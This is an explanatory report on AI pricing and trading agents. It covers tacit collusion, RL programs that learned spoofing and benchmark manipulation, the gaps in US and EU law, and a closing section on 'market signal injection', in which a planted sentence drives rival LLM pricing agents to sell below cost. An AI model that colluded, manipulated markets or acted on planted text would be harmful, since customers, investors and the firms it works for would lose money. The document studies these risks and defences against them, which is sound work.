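More competitors may lower prices. With DeepSeek agents, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three firms, 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee found strong collusion among four firms using some other models. He gave each firm the cheapest current model from one of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and ran every market for 200 rounds. The index was 0.79 when all four firms used Claude, 0.72 with Gemini and 0.24 with DeepSeek. It was about zero with GPT, though again because prices drifted above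 the joint-monopoly level.

Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude tended to be less collusive. Only the market with one firm from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Customers in a town whose four shops used four different providers would be better off, but they can't rely on the shops choosing that way.

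The evidence on instructions not to collude is mixed. GPT-5-mini followed one so strictly that it priced just above cost, where each firm would earn about a tenth of its normal competitive profit, and few firms would keep such an instruction. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written ban had no reliable effect in a market where pairs of firms chose how much to produce instead of setting prices. An outside system that monitored the market and imposed penalties worked much better, cutting severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Their experiment covered six combinations of models with 90 runs for each policy, compared with five runs per condition for GPT-5-mini, so it is the better guide to how much a firm can rely on an instruction alone.

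### The missing agreement

In these experiments, the agents only reacted to prices that any customer could also see, so customers could pay a cartel's prices without the agreement that cartel law requires. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour by competitors is not an offence in itself. European law likewise lets a firm adapt to what its rivals do, as long as it does so independently. (Agents that can email one another sometimes form open cartels, but those are an ordinary offence.)

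A firm that uses a pricing agent may well intend to keep prices high. For example, a retailer could try both of the instructions given to GPT-4 in a simulation and choose one because it leads to higher prices. Any firm may lawfully intend to charge more, and this retailer has made no arrangement with its rivals, who may never learn what it did.

An agent that follows the law would not solve this problem. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not. A seller could rely on that answer in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices. The answer may be legally accurate, because an agent that avoids starting a price war has not joined a cartel. An agent that avoids harm would have a reason to cut its price at its owner's expense, even though the law does not require it to.

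There are practical reasons for requiring an agreement. A court can order two managers to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices of the station across the road. It could order the station to charge a competitive price, but it would then have to work out that price and keep updating it.

The US consumer law against unfair practices might seem to cover this pricing, since it requires neither agreement nor intent. The injury to drivers in the German study would be substantial when added up across all drivers. Prices rose by about 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted the software, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Drivers could not easily avoid the increase if every nearby station charged the same. The case is stronger on these two points than the one against the supermarket that times its discounts.

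The FTC has nevertheless rarely used its unfairness authority against high prices. It would have to identify an unfair act other than the high price itself, or it would become a general price regulator, a role Congress never clearly gave it. As in a cartel case, it is also unclear what the FTC could order the station to stop doing.

The FTC has also tried to use Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition against four makers of petrol additives. It accused them of keeping prices high without an agreement, through practices such as announcing increases in advance. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), an appeals court overturned the agency's order. Without an agreement, the court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason. A shop that uses an agent to save staff time has a legitimate reason. The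 FTC would have a stronger case against the retailer that chose its instructions because they softened competition, but only if an investigator found the record of its tests.

### Shared software and RealPage

The law can more easily reach rivals that share a supplier. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and vacancies, and that RealPage used the data to recommend rents to all of them. Such an arrangement leaves evidence that independent agents do not: contracts between each landlord and RealPage, and a flow of private information between competitors through the supplier.

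The parties proposed a settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. It would bar the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents and allow the company to train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old.

Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal data as support for this approach, because prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. The support is indirect, since the experiment withheld past prices, which are public in many markets, while the settlement concerns confidential records. Prices also stayed 42% above the competitive level with GPT-5-mini.

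Competitors do not break the law merely by sharing a supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The customers who sued did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Two shops that each subscribe to the same language model are more like these hotels than RealPage's landlords, and two shops that use different models are even less likely to be liable.

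### State laws, tests and audits

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, deals with "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. The data need not be confidential, so the definition might cover two shops that use the same model to read each other's public prices. But the law forbids using such an algorithm only as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. Neither applies to shops that act alone. AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. That helps when an agreement exists and proof is missing, but it does not make independent pricing illegal.

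New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, goes further but covers only rental housing, not other markets such as petrol or groceries. It applies to software that collects information such as rents from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents. Landlords can break the law by knowingly or recklessly following such recommendations, even if they have never spoken to one another. The law could arguably cover a landlord's own agent that collects rivals' rents from public listings, but a court might decide that it applies only when landlords supply the data themselves.

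A more general solution would be to judge the agent by its behavior. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, whether or not competitors had agreed to use them. An auditor could test for this by giving a copy of the agent an invented history in which a rival cuts its price.

Honest competitors also respond to price cuts, which makes punishment hard to identify. In the standard market, if a rival drops its price from 1.92 to 1.66, the most profitable reply for that round alone is about 1.55. An agent that cuts to 1.55 is competing, but one that cuts to 1.40 and raises its price again as soon as its rival does is giving up profit to discipline the rival. An auditor can calculate the most profitable reply in a simulation, where the demand formula is known, but would have to estimate it for a real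 shop.

The auditor would also need to test the agent as the firm uses it, because inspecting only the model and its instructions would miss part of what keeps prices high. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high when they set a new price every round and saw their rivals' past prices in full. When the agents saw only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

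Regulators could instead judge only the effects and penalise firms whose agents push prices above the competitive level. They would not need to interpret an agent's strategy, but someone would still have to estimate the competitive price, and a shop may have high margins simply because people like it. Deciding which firm to fine would also be hard. In the mixed markets that Lee studied, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took more of the customers. A fine for raising prices would fall on the firm using Gemini and not on the firms that profited more.

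Online marketplaces could weaken tacit collusion without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which a platform destabilises collusion by steering customers towards cheaper sellers, so that a price cut wins more business before rivals can respond. This seems a sensible remedy for shops that sell through a marketplace, but it would not help customers of businesses that don't, such as two petrol stations on a country road.

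## Trading agents that distort prices without anyone's intent

Much as pricing agents can keep prices high, trading agents can hold back by placing smaller orders than competitors normally would. Prices then reflect less of what the best-informed traders know, and the investors on the other side of their trades lose more. Other trading programs have learned on their own to move prices in ways that would probably be market manipulation if a person had planned them. American law is hard to apply to a program that manipulates prices without anyone's intent, and even harder to apply to one that only holds back.

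### A simulated market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, people trade a contract that expires at the end of the round, such as an option on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- informed traders, two of them in the main version, who know exactly what the contract will pay;
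- noise traders, who buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash;
- investors who ignore news and simply buy more when the price is below its usual level, such as some pension funds and amateur chart-readers;
- a market maker, who sees only the total of the informed and noise traders' orders, sets the price and takes the other side of whatever is left over.

The price is p = v̄ + λy, where v̄ is the expected payout, y is the total of the informed and noise traders' orders, and λ is how far each unit ordered moves the price. An informed trader who buys x units of a contract that will pay v earns (v − p)x.

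Suppose the market expects a contract to pay $10, but the two informed traders know it will pay $13. Every unit either of them buys raises the price for both. If they compete, each ignores the cost to the other, and together they push the price to $12 on average. Compared with competition, a cartel would buy a quarter less, leaving the price at $11.50, and each member would earn an eighth more. But each member would be tempted to cheat, because raising its order by half would increase its own profit in that round by an eighth and reduce the other's by a quarter.

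Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs to make the informed traders' decisions, the same simple type of program that Calvano and colleagues used for pricing. Each program received the current contract's future payout and the previous contract's price and payout, then selected one of 15 order sizes. The programs could not communicate or see each other's orders. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

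The table shows the result when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news. The prices for the $13 contract follow from the model's formulas.

| | Competition | Learning programs | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion index | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Profit per informed trader | Baseline | About +10% | +12.5% |
| Average price of the $13 contract | $12.00 | $11.75 | $11.50 |
| Average pricing error | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.50 |

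The programs therefore made the pricing error about a quarter larger than it would have been under competition.

### Two routes to the same profit

In the quiet market, the programs learned to punish each other. A program cannot see its rival's order, but it can compare the last price with the last payout. If the price moved only moderately towards the payout, both programs must have traded cautiously, and they trade cautiously again. If the price moved too far, both place large orders in the next round, and both earn less.

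Dou and colleagues tested this by inserting an unexpected order after the programs had settled. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. An order of 2.5% made both programs trade more aggressively in the next round, and an order of 15% had about the same effect. This pattern is consistent with a fixed trigger but not with a gradual adjustment. When the researchers withheld the previous price from the programs, the collusion index fell to zero.

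Punishment does not work in a market with heavy noise trading, because a program cannot distinguish price moves caused by its rival from those caused by noise traders. The programs still earned about as much there, because both had learned to trade too cautiously. Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy heavily too. The price jumps above the contract's value, the program loses a lot, and it gives large orders such a low score that it rarely tries them again. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a windfall and scores large orders too high, but it then repeats them often enough to correct the mistake. Only the scores that are too low tend to persist. When both programs have this bias, neither pushes the price far, and each profits because the other also avoids large orders.

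Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". They confirmed the difference by forcing one program to place a larger order for a single round. In the quiet market, both programs then traded aggressively. In the noisy market, the forced program earned more, and its rival lost money but did not respond.

This makes the bias less stable than the punishment. A firm with a better program could place larger orders in the noisy market without provoking any response, and would have good reason to. Competition between developers might therefore remove some of the bias, but it would be less likely to remove the punishment, because a program that can detect punishment has an incentive to avoid it.

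### What other investors lost

In the quiet market, each program earned about 54 units of money per round, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108 in total. Two competing traders with the same information would have taken about 98 from them, so the programs' collusive restraint cost them only about 10 more. In the noisy market, the investors who ignored the news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

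An extra loss of 10% is small for any one investor, who cannot know what the price would have been under competition. Inaccurate prices can also harm people who never trade. For example, an airline may use the price of oil contracts to decide how many flights to schedule, and a bank may use share prices to decide whom to lend to.

The column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements or wrongdoing without intent. Brown is right about the word's ordinary meaning, and its legal meaning is mostly the same. But the conduct costs other investors money whether or not it is called collusion.

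Doubts about realism are more serious. The two informed traders know the payout perfectly, which no two hedge funds do. Collusion weakened as the number of traders increased to nine. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to learn, although Dou and colleagues reply that funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. They describe the work as a proof of concept. The working paper has not completed peer review, and they list it as under revision for the *American Economic Review* since July 2025. Nobody has shown that trading programs collude this way on a real exchange.

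### Programs that learn to manipulate

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. For example, a trader who owns 1,000 shares places large bids just below the best current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids. The first trader then sells them the shares and cancels the large bids.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, studied whether a trading program would discover spoofing. The simulated stock market had 1,010 other traders, including ten fast ones that predicted short-term price moves from the list of waiting orders. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to check that spoofing was profitable. It was, at the expense of the ten fast traders. The slower traders did better, presumably because the fast ones could no longer exploit them.

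Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning program that could buy, sell, bid slightly below the market, cancel, or wait. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The program was not rewarded for misleading anyone, but it learned to spoof because that was the most profitable strategy.

Rauterberg reports similar experiments on benchmarks, which are prices that contracts refer to. Suppose a fund has agreed to sell a million shares at the day's average market price. By buying shares in the market at a loss of $20,000, it could raise the average by 5 cents and earn an extra $50,000 on the contract. Rauterberg and his co-authors trained programs only to maximise profit, and the programs learned to do this under two different learning methods. The other traders in the market gained on the whole because the program overpaid them, so they had no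 reason to complain. The losers were mostly outsiders whose contracts depended on the same benchmark.

A program can profit from moving prices using only ordinary trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which an order ten times as large moves the price only about 26% further. In such a market, a trader can push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large orders that lower it by less. A learning program given no description of how the market worked found profitable strategies of this kind unless random price swings were too large, which suggests that such swings protect some real markets.

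### Where an American claim fails

To win a manipulation case in the United States, the SEC or an investor must prove a manipulative act and scienter, and must attribute that scienter to someone.

Spoofing easily counts as a manipulative act because the cancelled orders give a false picture of demand. Completed trades are harder to classify. Some American courts find manipulation only if the trader fed false information into the market. Others accept that the trader's purpose can make a real trade manipulative, as a federal appeals court did in *Markowski v. SEC* (2001). Under that approach, the benchmark trades would be manipulative if a person had made them to move the benchmark. But if only purpose separates a manipulative trade from a lawful one, a program without a purpose may not have committed a manipulative act.

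Dou and colleagues' programs do not meet this requirement under either approach. They deceived no one, and every order they placed was real. Prices were inaccurate because the programs did not trade more, and no American law requires a trader to act on all the information it has.

Scienter is missing in all four experiments. The researchers wanted to see what the programs would do, but a firm that trained the same programs might want only profit. The statute governing futures markets defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Byrd points out that guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, does not treat reckless trading as spoofing. A firm that carelessly let its program learn to spoof might therefore not break the rule.

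A court willing to find intent would still have to decide whose it was. The programmer chose the reward, a trader switched the program on, a manager approved the budget, and an outside company may have built the model. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". In another article in the firm's series, he writes that the whole regime "depends on pinpointing who decided what, and why". A company has intent only through its people, and in these cases perhaps none of them decided to move the price.

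In 2014, the SEC fined the trading firm Athena Capital Research $1 million for using a program to push closing prices. People had designed the program for that purpose and had discussed it in emails. Intent would be harder to prove if a program learned the same strategy by trial and error, because there would be no such emails.

### The European definition turns on effect

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, depends less on the trader's intent. Under Article 12, a trade, order or other behaviour is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures the price at an abnormal or artificial level. A trader has a defence if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The article expressly covers orders placed by algorithm. Regulators can impose administrative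 fines without proving intent, and member states must set the maximum fine for a company at no less than €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. Intent matters mainly for criminal charges, which a separate directive covers.

The likely results differ more between kinds of conduct than between the two legal systems:

| What the program learned | US manipulation law | EU Market Abuse Regulation |
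|---|---|---|
| To spoof | Scienter missing | Breach |
| To push a benchmark | Act depends on purpose, scienter missing | Probable breach |
| To buy in small orders and sell in large ones | Act depends on purpose, scienter missing | Arguable |
| To hold back while a rival does the same | Act and scienter missing | Doubtful |

One could argue that holding back secures the price at an artificial level, since competition would have moved the contract to $12 and the programs left it at $11.75. A regulator would then have to establish the competitive price, which is at least as hard on an exchange as for a shop, because traders disagree about what a contract is worth. Each firm could also give a legitimate reason for a small order, because informed traders normally trade cautiously to keep the market maker from guessing what they know.

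Legal scholars see gaps in the European approach even for more familiar manipulation. *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that opaque learning programs can defeat traditional tests of liability, including those for intent and causation. Defining manipulation by its effect removes much of the problem of intent. But an authority still has to trace the false signal to one program among dozens that were reacting to one another at the same moment, and then to a person or firm it can hold responsible. The article treats tacit collusion between trading programs as a separate risk from manipulation.

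### Four ways existing law might already reach the conduct

American lawyers have several answers to the scienter problem. Together, these considerably narrow the legal gap for spoofing, but they do little about programs that distort prices by holding back trades.

Where a court accepts recklessness as scienter, the case against a careless firm grows stronger as research accumulates. A firm that trained a program purely for profit in 2015 could say that nobody had warned it of the risk of spoofing, but that risk has since been published, and a firm that now trains one the same way without checking it for spoofing is ignoring it. Recklessness must still concern a deception, however, and the programs in Dou and colleagues' study did not deceive anyone.

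**Failure to supervise.** Brokers and investment advisers can be liable for poor supervision even if their managers had no bad intent. But under the securities statute, the charge requires a violation by another person. If the program's conduct is not a violation because nobody intended it, the supervisor may also escape liability. Firms registered with the CFTC can break its supervision rule even if no other violation occurred. A futures firm that let its program spoof for months could therefore have trouble defending itself, though a firm whose program traded too cautiously would probably have little trouble.

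The SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. A broker can violate the rule without intending to. In 2013 the trading firm Knight Capital paid $12 million after faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market, an accident that cost Knight more than $460 million. The checks are designed to catch orders that are too large, too many or obviously mistaken. Programs that distort prices by trading timidly would pass every check, because their orders are smaller than those of honest competitors.

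A firm that discovers its program is spoofing and keeps using it can hardly deny intent. From then on, the law covers its conduct, although an investigator may still lack proof of what the firm knew. Liability for knowing deployment gives firms a reason not to check what their programs do, as does the EU's proposed rule on personalised prices, so it works best together with a duty to check. In the Dou case, however, a firm that checked would learn only that its program places modest orders and reacts to unusual prices, both of which are lawful.

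Antitrust law does not fill the remaining gap. Dou and colleagues note that the Sherman Act applies to collusion between securities traders, but it requires an agreement, as it does for petrol stations and shops. An agent built to follow the law would have reason to stop spoofing once it recognised the pattern, but no such reason to place larger orders.

### What American officials have said

The question became more pressing in 2026, when retail brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes Robinhood's Agentic Trading platform, on which an agent can read a news alert and place a trade without the customer's involvement. According to the article, the SEC and the CFTC are both developing frameworks for governing AI.

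On 23 June 2026, US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions in a letter that five colleagues also signed. They pointed out that brokers' disclaimers deny any duty to supervise, monitor or audit the agents. They asked what liability AI developers bear, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, and whether the SEC's powers are sufficient. They also asked a question that comes close to the Dou result, which was whether the SEC has evaluated the possibility that agents trained on similar data, or towards similar objectives, could contribute to herding, volatility or manipulation. They requested answers by 31 July.

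That spring, SEC Chairman Atkins, speaking for himself and not for the Commission, had said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He called it a mistake to think that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime, and promised not to dictate which models firms use. Taken literally, responsibility for outcomes is close to strict liability, which the manipulation rules do not currently impose. He more likely meant that firms cannot blame the software for a violation, which leaves open whether there was a violation.

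The SEC is also improving its own tools. The law firm Goodwin's note *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) reports that the agency created an AI task force in August 2025, whose projects include risk assessments for examinations. Better tools could help the SEC find missing evidence of spoofing, but they could not establish a violation where no one had the intent that spoofing requires.

In the last article of the Davis Polk series, Hall calls for prompt legislation from Congress instead of the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" that regulators took to crypto.

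### Proposed repairs and their cost to honest traders

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in December 2023 that would have removed the scienter requirement. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act would have made anyone who deploys an AI system liable for its violations of securities law, unless that person took reasonable steps to prevent them. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025. Rauterberg explains that the reasonable-steps exception would in effect have replaced scienter with a negligence standard. He favours a shift of this kind, towards lighter penalties that are easier to impose and rules that depend less on intent.

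Negligence seems a fair standard for learned spoofing, because firms can take steps to prevent it. Byrd trained a detector on 2.6 million short sequences of trading actions, about 3% of which came from the hand-written spoofer. The learning program then received less reward for a profitable sale the more its recent actions resembled spoofing. It stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it earned less than it could have. A court could reasonably expect a large trading firm to run a similar test. But the detector needs examples, so it can catch only the kinds of manipulation that somebody has already described.

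The Warner bill would not have applied to the programs of Dou and colleagues. It would have removed the need to prove a state of mind, but a court would still have had to find a manipulative act.

A pure effects test would go further and prohibit trading that distorts prices, whatever the reason. But honest trading also moves prices. A pension fund that sells $200 million of shares to pay its members will push the price down. Market makers constantly cancel orders as prices change, and Byrd shows how closely this resembles spoofing. The same eight actions (one purchase, three bids, one sale and three cancellations) look like spoofing in one sequence and innocent in another. If firms risked a fine whenever their trades moved a price, some would trade less on what they knew. Prices would then become less accurate, which is the same harm caused by the programs that held back. The EU's exception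 for legitimate reasons limits this problem, but it also protects traders who hold back.

Regulators could instead restrict how trading programs learn. The programs in the quiet market could not punish each other without a record of past prices. But Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity may strengthen the learning bias and so make programs trade even more cautiously. A regulator would have to know which mechanism was at work in a given market, and even the firms may not know that.

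Any rule of conduct would deal poorly with programs that hold back, because it would have to tell traders how much to buy. Increasing the number of informed traders seems more promising. With nine programs instead of two, collusion was weaker and prices were more accurate in both the quiet and the noisy market. Regulators could help more firms compete by making market data cheaper or requiring companies to publish more of it. They would not have to prove wrongdoing, and honest traders would lose only the profits they make because they have few competitors.

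## Experiments on manipulating a rival's pricing or trading agent

Programs that hold back from trading or keep prices high do so because they respond to what other programs do. A rival can exploit this by controlling what a program observes. Game theorists have studied how to steer a learning opponent using only real moves. In 2026, researchers tested attacks on the data, news and instructions that language-model agents read. They found that a single misleading sentence could wipe out a pricing agent's profits, and that planted text could change a trading decision.

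### Steering an opponent that learns

Suppose Ada and Ben sell bread in the same market. Each morning Ada bakes a normal or a large batch, and Ben's agent bakes a normal or a small one. The table shows the daily profits.

| | Ben's agent bakes a normal batch | Ben's agent bakes a small batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ada bakes a normal batch | Ada 6, Ben 6 | Ada 8, Ben 5 |
| Ada bakes a large batch | Ada 5, Ben 2 | Ada 7, Ben 3 |

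On any single day, Ada earns more from a normal batch, whatever Ben's agent does. The agent's best reply is also a normal batch, so both bakeries would normally earn 6 a day.

Now suppose Ben's agent learns by adding up what each batch size would have earned on all the days so far and baking the size with the higher total. Ada starts with two large batches, which put Ben's small batch ahead of his normal batch by 6 to 4. She then alternates between normal and large batches. The total for Ben's normal batch catches up by one point on her normal days and falls back by one on her large days, so it never overtakes the total for his small batch. Ben's agent keeps baking small batches, and Ada earns 8 and 7 in turn. After 100 days she has 747 instead of 600, and Ben has 397 instead of 600.

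Ada hasn't lied or made an agreement, and any baker is allowed to bake too much bread. A pricing agent might find such a pattern by trial and error, and an agent built only to follow the law would have no obvious reason to stop using it.

Ada's long-run average of 7.5 is the Stackelberg value of this game, the most she could earn by publicly committing to a pattern of baking and letting Ben choose his best reply. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that under mild assumptions a player can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. A no-regret learner is a program that does almost as well as if it had always taken the single action that turns out best in hindsight.

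That guarantee offers less protection than it seems to, because it compares the program's choices with the alternatives only against the moves its opponent actually made. Given what Ada baked, a small batch every day would have earned Ben 398, one more than his agent earned. The agent's regret is therefore almost zero, even though Ben is about 200 worse off than if Ada had not steered it.

Deng and colleagues showed that in some games where the learner has three or more actions, the steering player can earn more than the Stackelberg value if the learner favours whichever action has done best so far, as many common methods do. A stricter method, no-swap-regret learning, prevents this. For each action it used, a no-swap-regret learner could not have done much better by switching to another action on all the days it used that one. The steering player then earns at most the Stackelberg value,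 but Ada already earns no more than that, so the stricter method would not help Ben.

Ben might do better with an agent that baked a normal batch every day. Ada's pattern would then earn her only 5.5 on average, so she would have reason to stop. But the agent would also keep baking normal batches if demand for bread really fell.

Steering is harder in a realistic market. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient method can always come close to the best plan, even when the steering player knows both sides' payoffs and exactly how the learner updates. The proof assumes that P and NP differ, a widely held conjecture in computer science. The result concerns the hardest games, so it does not rule out a plan as simple as Ada's working against Ben.

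Learning agents may be harder to manipulate when there are more of them. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the player steering them earns less than the Stackelberg value. A market with only two sellers may therefore be more exposed to manipulation than one with many.

### Changing how a pricing agent sees the market

Ada has to bake real bread to mislead Ben's agent, but an agent that uses a language model can also be misled with text, which is cheaper to produce. In September 2026, researchers described an attack they call market signal injection, in which a rival changes only how market data is presented to another firm's pricing agent. The altered data contains no instruction about what to charge.

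They used the standard simulated market, with two or three firms, and had language models set all the prices for 300 rounds. Each agent knew the demand formula, its costs and the recent prices. The researchers altered the market information that one firm's agent received, in one of three ways:

- **Number format:** for example, they wrote competitors' prices in words or in cents.
- **Order:** they rearranged the list of firms and prices.
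- **Commentary:** they added a sentence about market conditions, such as stagnating demand.

The experiments covered nine open-weight models, plus three proprietary models in the two-firm market only. Almost every condition had five runs with different seed settings.

The gloomy sentence lowered profits the most. With Gemma-9B, a small Google model, it reduced the collusion index from −0.151 to −3.838. The index here is based on the firms' average profits over the last 50 rounds, and competition scores 0. In this market, a score of −1.95 means zero profit, and anything lower means that firms sold below cost. The table shows the results as average profit per firm with 100 customers a round. Competition would give 22.3 on this measure.

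| Model | Index without the sentence | Index with it | Profit without it | Profit with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 20.6 | −21.7 |
| Gemma-27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | 8.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-70B | 0.05 | −1.83 | 22.9 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | 10.0 | −21.0 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | 2.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
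| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 29.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 30.6 | 17.6 |

The index fell by 2.76 with Llama-8B, 2.70 with Mistral-7B and 0.72 with Qwen-7B. Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o lost nearly all its profit, and Qwen-14B's index fell by almost twice as much as Qwen-7B's. Gemma-27B looks resistant only because it earned almost nothing before the attack.

The meaning of the sentence seems to matter more than its presence. The researchers tried three neutral sentences on three models, and none of the nine comparisons with the unaltered data showed a significant difference. A simple program that set prices using only the market formula kept its competitive profit throughout, as expected, because it did not read the commentary.

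Some format changes raised profits. When competitors' prices were written out in words, Qwen-32B's average profit rose from 5.7 to 22.1, about the competitive level. Much of Llama-8B's apparent gain from several formats may be chance, because its index without any attack was −1.19 in the main runs and +0.79 in the control runs. The gloomy sentence lowered the index to about −3 or below in both sets of runs.

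### Who gains from a rival's mistake

The agent that read the gloomy sentence cut its price and its competitors followed, so the attack harmed firms whose data nobody had altered. In two-firm markets, the competitor's price moved 83–99% as much as the target's. A competitor maximising its profit for that round would match only about 42% of a small cut, and would never follow a rival below cost.

Customers gained for as long as the low prices lasted. If both Gemma-9B firms charged the same price, their average loss implies that it was about 0.57 for a product that cost 1 to make. Under the demand formula, customers gained roughly what the firms lost. The sentence also undid the harm of tacit collusion where agents had been keeping prices above the competitive level, as the GPT-4o agents had.

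The index averages over firms, so it does not directly show how the attacker fared, but the price changes make it very unlikely that the attacker profited. The untouched Gemma-9B firm's price cut was 96% as large as the target's, so if the attacker had been that firm, it would also have sold at a loss.

An attacker who foresaw this could stop using its own agent to set prices. If the victim's price stayed at 0.57, the attacker's best price would be about 1.27, at which the formula gives it a profit of 1.5 a round, compared with about 20.6 before the attack. The victim would lose about 40 a round because it would serve nearly the whole market below cost. The attack makes sense only as a way to drive the victim out of business and then raise prices. It would be unusually cheap, since in ordinary predatory pricing the attacker itself has to sell at a loss. But a firm that lost money on every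 sale would probably notice well before it went bankrupt, and the researchers state that their simulations do not establish that a firm would leave the market.

Making a rival charge too much would be more profitable, because a firm that undercuts a rival charging the joint-monopoly price can earn nearly twice the competitive profit. The experiments did not produce a dependable way to do this. A sentence about steady demand raised the index with Qwen-7B but lowered it from 0.59 to −1.89 with GPT-4o-mini. Sentences about premium pricing and rising costs left Gemma-9B firms with almost no profit, possibly because prices rose so far that few customers bought.

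The attack works only if a rival can alter what the target's agent reads. A shop controls the format of its own price list and can issue a pessimistic press release, but it cannot normally insert a line into another firm's data feed before every pricing decision. The researchers used no real market data and presented no evidence that any firm has tried the attack.

### Two defences for pricing agents

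The researchers tested two defences. One deletes labelled commentary from the input and standardises some number formats. The other restricts the target's output so that its price cannot fall below cost, change by more than 15% in a round or go outside the range of $1.00 to $2.50.

| Model | No attack or defence | Gloomy sentence, no defence | Sentence with cleaned input | Sentence with price limits |
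|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 0.36 | −1.89 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

Cleaning the input worked better against this attack, but it handles only the kinds of text its designers anticipated. For example, it did not convert prices written in words. It can also remove useful news. The simulated agents did not need commentary on demand because they already knew the exact demand formula, but a real shop has no such formula, and a report that demand is weakening may well be true.

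The price limits prevented ruinous losses but left profits close to zero, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 they made the result worse. Even without an attack, the limits raised the profit index from −1.52 to 0.84 with Qwen-7B and from 0.43 to 0.90 with Gemma-9B, near the profits of a joint monopoly. A rule that stops an agent from cutting its price sharply also makes it a less aggressive competitor. A firm could install the limits as an honest security measure, and its customers would unknowingly pay higher prices.

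Developers might instead try to detect an attack from the model's internal activity. The researchers trained simple classifiers to do this on four models, and the classifiers separated attacked from normal cases perfectly in all eleven comparisons. But they were tested on the same kind of attack they had been trained on. They also did not distinguish a misleading sentence from honest news, and a detector that flagged every gloomy report would be of little use to a shop.

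### Attacks on teams of trading agents

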